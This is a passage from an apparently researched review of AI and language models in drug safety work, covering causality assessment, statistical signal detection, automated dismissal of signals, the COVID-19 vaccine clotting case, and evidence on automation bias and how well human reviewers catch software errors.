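In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) tested whether a patient's social circumstances change a model's answers. They took 1,000 FDA reports about cancer patients and asked ChatGPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B whether the reported event would happen. They then added one of 25 personal details, such as the patient's education, housing or religion.

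The answers changed a great deal depending on how the patient was described. ChatGPT-4o, in the role of a general practitioner, predicted the event for 76% of patients described as homeless and 52% of those described as homeowners. One explanation generated by Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B said that a college graduate might be less likely to fall because of better cognitive function.

The test used a leading prompt, which stated that the answer without the personal detail was "yes" and then told the model to incorporate the detail and re-evaluate. A model could change its answer just by following these instructions, so the study is much better evidence of how easily a prompt can steer these models than of how they treat such details unprompted. Some of the details may also affect health indirectly, as homelessness does, although Liu and colleagues treat all of them as clinically irrelevant.

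The models were also predicting events rather than judging what caused them, and Ohta and colleagues exclude pure forecasting from their review because of this distinction. A company could test causality judgments more directly by changing one social detail in an otherwise identical report, without drawing attention to it, and asking the model for a causality category. It would also need to run the unchanged report repeatedly to see how much the answer varies anyway, and give both versions to human assessors, who may be prejudiced too.

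### Could a consistent machine beat inconsistent experts?

Heckmann and colleagues argue in their July paper that if senior experts struggle to agree, nobody should expect a model to match one panel perfectly. They suggest asking whether the model is good enough for a first pass, with a person reviewing ambiguous cases. Supporters of automation can also argue that two patients with the same facts deserve the same assessment, and that a company can find and fix a consistent error more easily than the shifting habits of twenty physicians.

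Ha and colleagues' figures seem to support this, but they compare one model's agreement with itself to the agreement among three different people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.92 across five runs, and the three experts had a kappa of 0.76. A fairer comparison would have each expert reassess the same cases a few months later, or would measure how well different models agree with one another.

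Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness. The program that always answers "possible" is perfectly consistent. When independent experts make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them, but asking one model three times helps little if it repeats the same mistake. Suppose it attributes the event to gallstones whenever a report mentions abdominal pain. That will weaken every such case in a series on liver injury, and the evaluator may be reassured because the assessments agree. Disagreement between experts is useful too, because it shows which cases need another call to the hospital.

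The argument for consistency is strongest for unsolicited reports and weakest for reports from studies. The company must submit unsolicited reports whatever the causality judgement, so a consistent preliminary score would only help physicians decide what to read next. For reports from studies, the judgement can determine whether the company submits the case.

### Testing against cases with a known cause

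To show that a machine is better than experts, a study has to compare both with an answer that does not come from expert opinion. None of the language-model studies in the table did this.

Placebo-controlled trials are one source of such answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients on a medicine develop hives, against 10 of 1,000 on placebo. The medicine probably caused about 20 of the 30 cases, though nobody can say which, and it caused none of the 10. Researchers could write up all 40 cases as if every patient had taken the medicine, then give them to physicians and to the software. An assessor that rates many of the placebo cases "probable" is wrongly attributing ordinary illness to the medicine. Rating every case "doubtful" would also fail the test, because a good assessor should rate a clearly higher share of the 30 cases "probable" than of the 10. However, trials are usually too small to provide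 enough cases of a harm as rare as liver failure, and their records are much more detailed than a patient's phone call.

The researchers could also test assessments against whether the event returned when the patient restarted the medicine. They would hide everything that happened after the patient stopped taking it, ask for an assessment, and then compare that assessment with the outcome. They would need patients whose event did not return as well as patients whose event did. Even then, the sample would lean towards milder events, because doctors rarely restart a medicine after a dangerous event.

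Sometimes a later diagnosis settles a single case. If a stored blood sample from the woman with jaundice later showed acute hepatitis E, the infection would be a far better explanation than her tablet. A later change to the medicine's label is a poorer test. It shows that the medicine can cause a harm, but not that it did so in a given patient, and the regulator may have based the change on the same reports.

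In each test, the physicians and the software should get the same information. The reports should also be newer than the model's training data, because Ha and colleagues could not rule out that their models had been trained on the FDA's public reports.

Until software passes such tests, a company can use it to build the timeline, list possible other causes and mark the Naranjo questions that the report has too little information to answer. The physician should record a judgement before seeing any category the software proposes, which limits automation bias and gives the company two separate assessments to compare. If the assessments differ on a study case, a second physician should decide before anyone classifies the event as unrelated.

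## Detecting and confirming safety signals

Signal detection, which looks across many patients' reports, has been a form of computer triage for decades. Software shortlists unusual pairs of medicine and event, and people assess them. A newer idea is that software could also dismiss some of the shortlisted pairs.

### How a pair reaches the shortlist

Most screening looks for disproportionality, meaning that an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one medicine than of reports about other medicines. EMA measures this with the reporting odds ratio (ROR). An invented database of a million reports shows how the ratio works.

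| | Reports of the event | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 |
| All other medicines | *c* = 2,000 | *d* = 997,000 |

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (20 / 980) / (2,000 / 997,000) ≈ 10.2

The odds that a report mentions the event are about ten times higher for this medicine than for the others. To find the 95% interval, the software first calculates the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

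√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) ≈ 0.227

It then divides and multiplies 10.2 by *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.227, or about 1.56, which gives an interval from 6.5 to 15.9. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 20 reports.

*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* requires a pair to have at least three reports and an interval whose lower end is at least 1. Uppsala Monitoring Centre instead uses the information component, the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. In the example, the expected number is about two.

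If 10 of the 20 reports are duplicates, removing them halves the ratio to 5.1, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.5. The pair stays on the shortlist, but the evidence looks twice as strong as it is until someone removes the duplicates. Reports from two patients and one duplicate can meet the three-report minimum, and wrongly merging the reports of two of three patients can take a pair off the list.

### Why a high ratio does not establish cause

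*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that disproportionality measures cannot estimate risk. The database does not record how many people took the medicine without harm. A news story may prompt doctors to report an event they would otherwise have ignored. The disease that the medicine treats may also cause the event, so a migraine medicine will attract many reports of headache.

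A low ratio can also mislead. If one notorious medicine accounted for 1,000 of the 2,000 reports in the comparison group, it would mask the problem with the new medicine. Excluding the notorious medicine would roughly double the ratio, to about 20.

With a 95% interval, about 250 of every 10,000 drug-event pairs with no real association would pass the test by chance, adding false alarms. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a 2026 study of a group of immune-modulating medicines, reduced this problem by requiring four statistical methods to agree. That suits a study of a few medicines, but a regulator that screened its whole database this way would miss harms that only one method picks up.

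### Ranking the shortlist

In 2014, Uppsala Monitoring Centre began ranking drug-event pairs with vigiRank, which uses the quality of the reports as well as their number. Well-completed reports, recent reports, reports with a narrative and reports from several countries all raise a pair's score, as does disproportionality. The software adds up the weighted factors and converts the total to a score. Disproportionality alone gives a score of 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

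*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the first practical use of vigiRank. Staff worked down a ranked list of pairs, each made up of a new medicine and an important event. The researchers compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when disproportionality was the only basis for selecting pairs.

| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
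|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

This is evidence that ranking saves experts' time, but with only six signals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods. Caster and colleagues, who work there, call for independent verification, though they think these changes are unlikely to explain the result.

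The comparison does not show how many signals vigiRank missed. Staff stopped at a score of 0.061, so they did not reach any pair whose only support was disproportionality. Those pairs are in effect closed without review, and a centre should sample them to learn which signals it is missing.

The Dutch centre Lareb also built a model to rank drug-reaction pairs. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2017), in *A prediction model-based algorithm for computer-assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*, tested five candidate predictors on non-vaccine reports. The AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.740, and the proportion of potential signals rose from 12.3% to 19.4%. But the reference standard was the product information, so the model learned to recognise reactions that were already known. Caster and colleagues argue that it is more relevant to test against past signals as they stood when they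 emerged.

### What newer data and language models add

Organisations have also tried to detect signals in health records and insurance claims, where they can count the people who took a medicine without harm. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA recently completed three such studies, on semaglutide, erenumab and filgrastim. None produced a new signal, though the alerts matched what was already known about the medicines. In a European pilot using British primary care records, reviewers closed more than 400 of about 500 statistical signals at the first check. Only 2.9% of about 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019 rested on epidemiological data. So far, these sources seem better for investigating a suspected signal than for finding one, and screening them gives reviewers more alerts to dismiss.

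Language models can help evaluators gather evidence. In one experiment described by CIOMS, GPT-4 turned plain-language questions into database queries. It passed 8.3% of the tests when given only the database's structure, and 78.3% when also given a document explaining the business context. A query that runs but leaves out patients coded under a related term is much worse than one that fails to run, because the evaluator sees a case series that looks complete.

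A company in the CIOMS working group has built a similar tool that searches and summarises hundreds of thousands of safety documents. Its users checked the answers, but the company collected no formal measurements. Before relying on the tool to close a signal, the company should test whether it misses relevant documents by running it on old assessments for which all the relevant documents are already known.

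### Dismissing false alarms automatically

CIOMS also describes software that dismisses signals. The original study is Al-Azzawi, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Signal Detection in the Food and Drug Administration*, which used FDA reports on galcanezumab, a medicine that prevents migraine. The method works as follows:

1. The software compares galcanezumab with another migraine medicine and lists the events that are disproportionately frequent.
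2. For each event, a decision tree looks for other medicines that patients in the two groups took at different rates.
3. A person checks whether the label of any such medicine lists the event.
4. If it does, the software removes the patients who took that medicine and recalculates the ratio.
5. If the result is no longer statistically significant, the software dismisses the signal.

Comparisons with four medicines produced 399 signals, of which the method dismissed 59. An event can count more than once because it can appear in several comparisons. The results depended heavily on the comparison medicine. Fremanezumab, the most similar to galcanezumab, gave 22 signals and no dismissals, while amitriptyline, an older antidepressant that also prevents migraine, gave 136 signals and 18 dismissals.

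The method also reduced the number of cases someone would have to read for the signals that remained. The largest reduction was 26% according to the abstract and 23% according to the results section. The label check was still manual, and Al-Azzawi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a major part of the work.

The researchers validated the decision tree on simulated data, where it correctly identified the medicine they had planted as an alternative cause. They did not test whether the 59 dismissed signals were really false. Even finding all 59 to be false would have proved little. If 1.2% of such signals are real, as in Uppsala's earlier screening, then 59 signals picked at random would contain fewer than one real signal on average, and none about half the time. Durand (2025), an EMA staff member, says in the presentation *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*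 that testing needs to pay special attention to this rarity.

The reasoning is also flawed, because another medicine that can cause an event did not necessarily cause it in these patients. Suppose 6 of 1,000 reports on a new medicine describe liver failure, against 0.2% of reports on other medicines. The ratio is 3.0, and its interval starts at 1.3. If three of the six patients also took paracetamol, removing their reports cuts the ratio to about 1.5 and the lower end of the interval to 0.5, so the software dismisses the signal. But the new medicine may be dangerous specifically when patients take it with paracetamol, in which case the removed reports were evidence of the interaction.

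If validating a signal takes a day, dismissing 59 signals saves one evaluator about twelve weeks. But suppose one of those signals was real, and the medicine causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 of the 50,000 people who start it each month. Each month of delay then harms about five more people, or 60 in a year. Fewer people are harmed if new reports quickly reopen the signal, so an automatic dismissal should never be permanent.

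The decision tree helps an evaluator see which other medicines might explain a pattern. It could also lower a signal's priority, provided the removed cases stay visible. For serious events, a person should read the removed cases before anyone closes the signal. CIOMS also notes the study's emphasis on expert review of the software's findings.

### Harms unlike anything in the past

Software that learns from past reports may handle an unprecedented harm badly. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, examine this risk in the intake and processing of reports and conclude that companies can manage it. A "black swan" is an unexpected event with severe consequences that seems predictable afterwards. Kjoersvik and Bate use the term for an unexpected signal that greatly changes the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks.

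They distinguish harms that surprise doctors from harms that look unusual in the data, and their historical examples show why this matters.

| Harm | Did it surprise doctors? | Did it look unusual in the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel obstruction after RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine | No, it was plausible | Only in the number of reports for the pair |
| Heart rhythm disturbance with cisapride, a stomach medicine | Yes | Only in the number of reports for the pair |
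| Abdominal scarring with practolol, a heart medicine | Yes | Yes, and the reports were non-specific |
| Autoimmune-like disorders with silicone breast implants | Yes | Timely reports were missing |

Software can find patterns only in reports that people submit. It should have little trouble processing reports about cisapride, because the heart problem was already a familiar event with a standard code. Practolol is harder because the reports described a new condition in vague terms.

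Kjoersvik and Bate warn that badly designed software could hide a new harm by misclassifying a sudden group of similar reports as duplicates, "correcting" a strange but true value, or failing to extract a crucial detail. Their safeguards include monitoring for changes in the data, running two independent methods, and allowing the software to defer to human review instead of making a prediction.

The last safeguard works only if the software detects that a report is unfamiliar, so a company should test it with reports of conditions deliberately left out of the training data. The article presents an argument and does not report such a test. Its authors worked for the drug companies MSD and GSK, and the industry group TransCelerate BioPharma supported the work.

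### The clotting syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, a few people developed dangerous blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Early trials had detected no major adverse effects. By 10 March, the EMA had reported 30 cases of clotting among more than 5 million recipients in Europe, according to *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*.

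That number alone was not alarming. If one adult in 1,000 has a clot in a vein each year, about 190 of any 5 million adults will have one within two weeks by chance. The cases that stood out combined clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

Doctors treating the patients recognised the pattern of clots with low platelets. The rapid review *To what extent AstraZeneca ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine is safe and effective?* summarises two of the early reports. Schultz and colleagues described five patients who fell ill 7 to 10 days after a first dose, among just over 130,000 vaccinated people. Scully and colleagues described 23 patients and tested for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein involved in clotting. By late September 2021, the UK regulator had received 421 reports of major clots with low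 platelets, or 15.1 per million first or unknown doses.

Several automated steps could have hidden the syndrome:

- **Extraction.** If the software recorded the clot but missed a platelet count buried in the narrative, the report would look like an ordinary clot.
- **Coding.** *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* had to combine four MedDRA terms to find clots in the brain's veins. Eight reports spread evenly over four terms would leave two under each, below the usual minimum of three.
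- **Duplicate check.** Many early patients were women of similar age who had received the same vaccine in the same weeks. Software could have merged some of them.
- **Screening.** Standard statistics test one event at a time, so they could miss a syndrome defined by two events in the same patient.

Automatically dismissing reports might have done the most damage. Doctors often treat clots with heparin, which can itself cause low platelets and clotting. If reports listed heparin among the patient's medicines, a method like that of Al-Azzawi and colleagues could have treated it as the alternative cause and removed the cases. They warn that a report may list medicines given to treat the event, but someone would have to check the dates to identify them. The contraceptive pill could have caused a similar error. Its label lists clots, and *A systematic review of vaccine-induced thrombotic thrombocytopenia*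 found that 72% of the patients in published AstraZeneca cases were women and that the average age of all the patients was 43.

Software could also have revealed the syndrome sooner. It could have searched narratives for clots and low platelets together, or prompted staff to ask for a platelet count whenever a recently vaccinated patient had a clot. However, someone would first have had to think of the combination. Software that groups similar reports without being told what to look for avoids this requirement, but it produces many meaningless groups. A regulator could compare these designs by replaying the reports from early 2021 in the order they arrived and recording when each design would have alerted someone.

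Confirming the signal was also difficult. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* used health records to compare vaccines. In one UK analysis, clots with low platelets were 1.3 times as common after a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine as after a first dose of Pfizer's (interval 0.95 to 1.79). This analysis counted clots of any kind, which may have diluted the rare syndrome. A rule that closed a signal whenever the interval included 1 would have closed this one, even though the comparison group had nearly two million people.

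### People miss rare patterns too

The clotting case is weaker evidence for human review of reports than it first appears, because the doctors who described the syndrome saw the patients themselves and could order further tests. Automating report processing would not remove those doctors, but it could garble their reports or cause them to be overlooked. A regulator therefore needs a way for a worried doctor to speak directly to an evaluator, however well its software performs.

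Human detection was also uneven. *Responding to COVID-19 vaccine-related safety events* gives reporting rates for the syndrome ranging from 0.2 per million doses in Asian countries to 17.6 in Nordic countries. Early in the vaccination campaign there was no clear case definition, and places with limited diagnostic capacity may not have recognised cases. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in risk.

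Kjoersvik and Bate add that nobody can be certain manual processing has always helped to identify black swans. Some experts rejected a link between cisapride and the reported reactions because it seemed medically implausible, even as reports accumulated. A disproportionality ratio does not depend on what doctors find plausible, so statistical screening is worth keeping even where experts review every serious report.

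People and software are thus likely to miss different things, so an organisation can let either one open a signal but require a person to close it. It should also send evaluators any report that describes an unfamiliar combination of events.

### Deciding what to do about a risk

The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter and stresses that listing a medicine does not mean the medicine causes the harm. After evaluating a signal, the agency may decide that no action is necessary, require a label change or a risk management programme, gather more data, or suspend or withdraw the medicine.

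The right decision depends on the alternatives as well as the size of the risk. Suppose a vaccine causes 15 severe clots per million doses and prevents 300 deaths. If there is no other vaccine, withdrawing it would cause far more deaths than it prevented. If an equally effective vaccine without this risk is available, there is little reason to accept the 15 clots. The right decision may also vary with age, because young people may face most of the clotting risk but benefit little from protection against a disease that mainly kills the old.

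Software can calculate the outcomes for each group and show how they change with the assumptions. Norén's objection to automating the weighing of benefits and risks still applies, because no calculation can establish how much risk a young person should accept for the benefit of others. Regulators have to make that judgement and defend it to the people affected. They often have to decide before the evidence is complete, because waiting for more data is also a decision to let patients keep taking the medicine.

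## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Wu and colleagues want final decisions in drug safety to stay under human oversight. Oversight protects patients only if reviewers notice the software's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. People do both imperfectly, and if the software is rarely wrong, their review can add more errors than it removes.

### The arithmetic of a review

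Three quantities determine how many errors remain after a person has checked a machine's output:

- *e*, the machine's error rate;
- *c*, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects;
- *o*, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

The machine gets a case wrong with probability *e*, and the error survives the review with probability 1 − *c*. It gets a case right with probability 1 − *e*, and the reviewer then spoils the answer with probability *o*. Together, these give

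**error after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o***

Suppose software misclassifies the seriousness of 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors but wrongly override 1% of its correct answers. Of 10,000 cases, the software gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 300 of these and wrongly change 95 of the 9,500 correct answers, which leaves 295 errors. Review therefore reduces the error rate from 5% to 2.95%.

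A better version of the software gets only 1% of cases wrong, or 100 in 10,000. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake, and they catch only 40 of the 100. They also change 99 of the 9,900 correct answers to wrong ones, so 159 cases end up wrong. The error rate is 1.59% with review and 1% without it.

Human review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *o* is the share of its correct answers that they override. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and override 1% of correct answers, the machine's error rate has to be above about 2.4% for review to reduce the number of errors.

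This count treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the software's 100 errors were all serious cases labelled non-serious. If the 99 wrong overrides all changed non-serious cases to serious, reviewers would correct 40 missed serious cases but add 99 unnecessarily urgent reports. Most companies should accept that. If the wrong overrides all changed serious cases to non-serious, reviewers would correct 40 missed serious cases but mislabel 99 others. A company should therefore run the calculation separately for missed serious cases and for false alarms.

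Staff can also review only the cases that the software's uncertainty scores flag. Suppose the scores flag 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Mistakes are now common enough that staff catch 60% of them again, so they correct 42 and miss 28. They also wrongly change about 9 of the 930 correct answers. The 9,000 unread cases contain the other 30 errors, so about 67 of the 10,000 cases end up wrong, or 0.67%.

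| Machine error rate of 1%, 10,000 cases | Machine errors left | Errors added by reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staff review every case | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Staff review the riskiest tenth | 58 | 9 | 67 |

If staff still caught only 40% of the errors in the riskiest tenth, the total would be about 81 errors, fewer than with no review. The design depends much more on how many of the errors are in the tenth selected using the scores. With a 60% catch rate, that tenth must contain at least 17 of the 100 errors for review to lower the total.

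### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias produces two types of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI in software security that summarises research on the bias in people. Errors of commission occur when someone follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. A case processor makes an error of commission by accepting the wrong MedDRA term, and an error of omission by overlooking a hospital stay that the software failed to extract.

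*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the physicians given wrong advice were right in only about 62% of the cases where it was wrong.

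The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may therefore have been larger. Because everyone was trained, the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not solve the problem.

An older experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

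Experts are less prone to automation bias, but not immune to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training. It tested only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Some machine errors get past reviewers because the case is difficult and the reviewer would have got it wrong anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung disease with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93 readings, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so the AI turned a correct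 diagnosis into an incorrect one only 12 times.

A company therefore cannot estimate *c* from its staff's accuracy on ordinary cases. Staff who judge seriousness correctly 95% of the time may do far worse on the reports the software gets wrong. Warning staff about automation bias would help little with those reports, but sending the reports to a specialist might help a great deal.

### From the trials to the formula

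Two recent studies contain enough detail to calculate every quantity in the formula, and they have opposite results.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which two junior pharmacists checked 213 hospital prescriptions with and without a language model. Without the model, they found only 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions. The model flagged all 62, but also flagged 15 appropriate ones. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these false alarms and wrongly overrode one correct alert.

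Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, according to the published counts, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

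The table puts these results beside those from pathology and mammography. The percentages are calculated from each study's counts or accuracy figures.

| Task | Machine's error rate | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*o*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 7.0% | 67% (10 of 15) | 0.5% (1 of 198) | 2.8% |
| Skin disease questions | 12.5% | 34% (31 of 92) | 10% (67 of 644) | 17.4% |
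| Lung pathology | 2.3% | At most 23% (27 of 120) | – | – |
| Mammograms, simulated AI | 30% | 20% to 46% | 18% to 20% | About 29% to 38% |

The pharmacists improved on the machine because they could easily check its alerts. Every alert came with evidence from the medicine's package insert, and the pharmacists only had to reject the incorrect alerts. The dermatology questions were harder to settle by looking something up. In most of their wrong overrides, the physicians kept an incorrect first answer after CORA had given them the right one.

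The prescription study is the closest match to checking case reports, but its 67% applies only to false alarms. The model missed no inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists had no omissions to catch. If it had missed one, they would probably have found it no more than 55% of the time, their rate when working without the model. They also spent only 1.12 minutes on each prescription with the model's help, compared with 2.33 minutes without it. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may not look closely at prescriptions without an alert.

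Catch rates in these studies range from about 20% to 67%, so a figure from one study can't justify a different system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Do people and AI together beat AI alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

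Those experiments mostly predate medical trials of large language models, but later trials had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians gained little from using GPT-4, even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the physicians without it.

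*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI did help physicians. In a 2025 trial, access to GPT-4 improved their decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither trial showed a clear advantage for physicians using AI over AI alone.

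These trials are weak evidence for removing people from drug safety review, because the physicians worked on written cases in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts and an accepted answer existed. A safety physician often has to notice that a fact is missing and ask for it. But the trials also give companies reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will improve a good system. A company should test the software alone, staff alone and the two together on the same cases, because leaving out any of the three can hide a problem. In the dermatology study, comparing physicians with and without CORA would not have shown that CORA did better alone.

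### Rare mistakes are harder to find

People who search for something rare miss it more often than people who search for something common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

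Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known results into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

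Because of this low-prevalence effect, the arithmetic above lowered the catch rate from 60% to 40% when the software's error rate fell from 5% to 1%. A reviewer who checks 100 cases a day encounters five mistakes at the higher error rate and one at the lower. The drop in catch rate is an assumption, because the classic experiments used images, and checking a narrative against a form is a different task. The lung pathology trial had the lowest machine error rate in the table and one of the lowest catch rates, which fits the effect but does not prove it, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

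The trials with deliberate errors probably overstate how well people would supervise a good system. Wrong advice appeared in half of the flawed group's cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms, often enough to give reviewers good reason to stay alert. When a company's software is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who accepts an answer without much thought will nearly always be right, and that habit is hard to suspend for the one answer that is wrong.

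### What happens when drug safety staff check AI

Two studies come closer to the daily work of drug safety, but neither measures how many of the machine's errors the staff catch. The estimates of *c* in the table therefore come from other fields.

*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues, 2025) studied three members of the drug safety team at Bayer in France. The tool drafted letters asking patients and health professionals for missing case details, and staff corrected the drafts before sending them. After adjusting for differences between cases, the researchers estimated a time saving of 23.3%.

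Staff wrote all 48 letters without the tool before writing the 74 with it, although the paper's title describes a crossover study. One of the three staff members was new, so some of the saving may reflect practice. The researchers did not assess the reliability of the drafts, but they did compare reply rates, which were 42% without the tool and 36% with it. The difference could easily be chance, but with so few letters, the true fall could also be more than 20 percentage points. That would matter because an unanswered letter can leave a physician unable to judge the cause of a liver failure.

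*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised crossover study in which 17 clinical trial staff read patients' notes and recorded six types of harm from cancer immunotherapy, including inflammation of the liver and of the heart muscle. In one condition, software filled in the labels first and highlighted the text supporting each one.

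With the software, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. Staff got all six current severity grades right in 25.9% of notes with the software and 19.4% without it. Agreement between staff rose much more, from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other, on a scale like kappa's.

Despite that agreement, about 19% of the individual grades for current events were still wrong with the software's help. Unless the answer key was at fault, staff must have made many of the same mistakes to agree so closely and be wrong so often. Gallifant and colleagues think that staff probably anchored on the software's suggestions, but say that their study could not distinguish greater consistency from complacency.

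Low disagreement between reviewers is poor evidence that a review is working. The correction rate has the same weakness. If staff change 3% of the software's entries one year and 1% the next, the software may have improved, or the staff may be checking less carefully. Only an independent check of cases that staff have already approved can show which explanation is right.

### Losing the skill to check

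Reviewers who rely on software for years may also become less able to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it to help find growths in the bowel.

HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall, but exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex.

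An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that some people may not care about lost skills if AI finds more cancers overall, but that a biased system could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. This risk also applies to drug safety.

If drug safety reviewers' skill declined by the same proportion, about a fifth, reviewers who had caught 60% of the machine's errors would catch about 47%. With a machine error rate of 5%, and reviewers wrongly overriding 1% of its correct decisions, the error rate after review would rise from 2.95% to about 3.6%. This is only an illustration, because finding adenomas unaided and checking a case report are different skills. The larger danger may come when the software is unavailable, or when a company switches it off after finding a fault and asks staff to process cases by hand for the first time in three years.

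Case processors who start out using AI may never learn to process cases without it, which is a separate problem from skill loss among endoscopists who learned without AI. A company could have every processor complete a small share of cases from scratch each month. This is a sensible precaution and also gives the company a current human baseline, but the endoscopy study did not test whether such practice preserves skill.

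### Countermeasures

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on an AI less when they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The physicians in the dermatology study all did this, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. Deciding first may also make people reluctant to give up a wrong answer, which would raise *o*. Reviewers still have to make the original judgement themselves, so the method suits decisions where an error matters a lot, such as causality in a study case or a borderline judgement of seriousness. For routine data entry, it would remove most of the reason for having the software.

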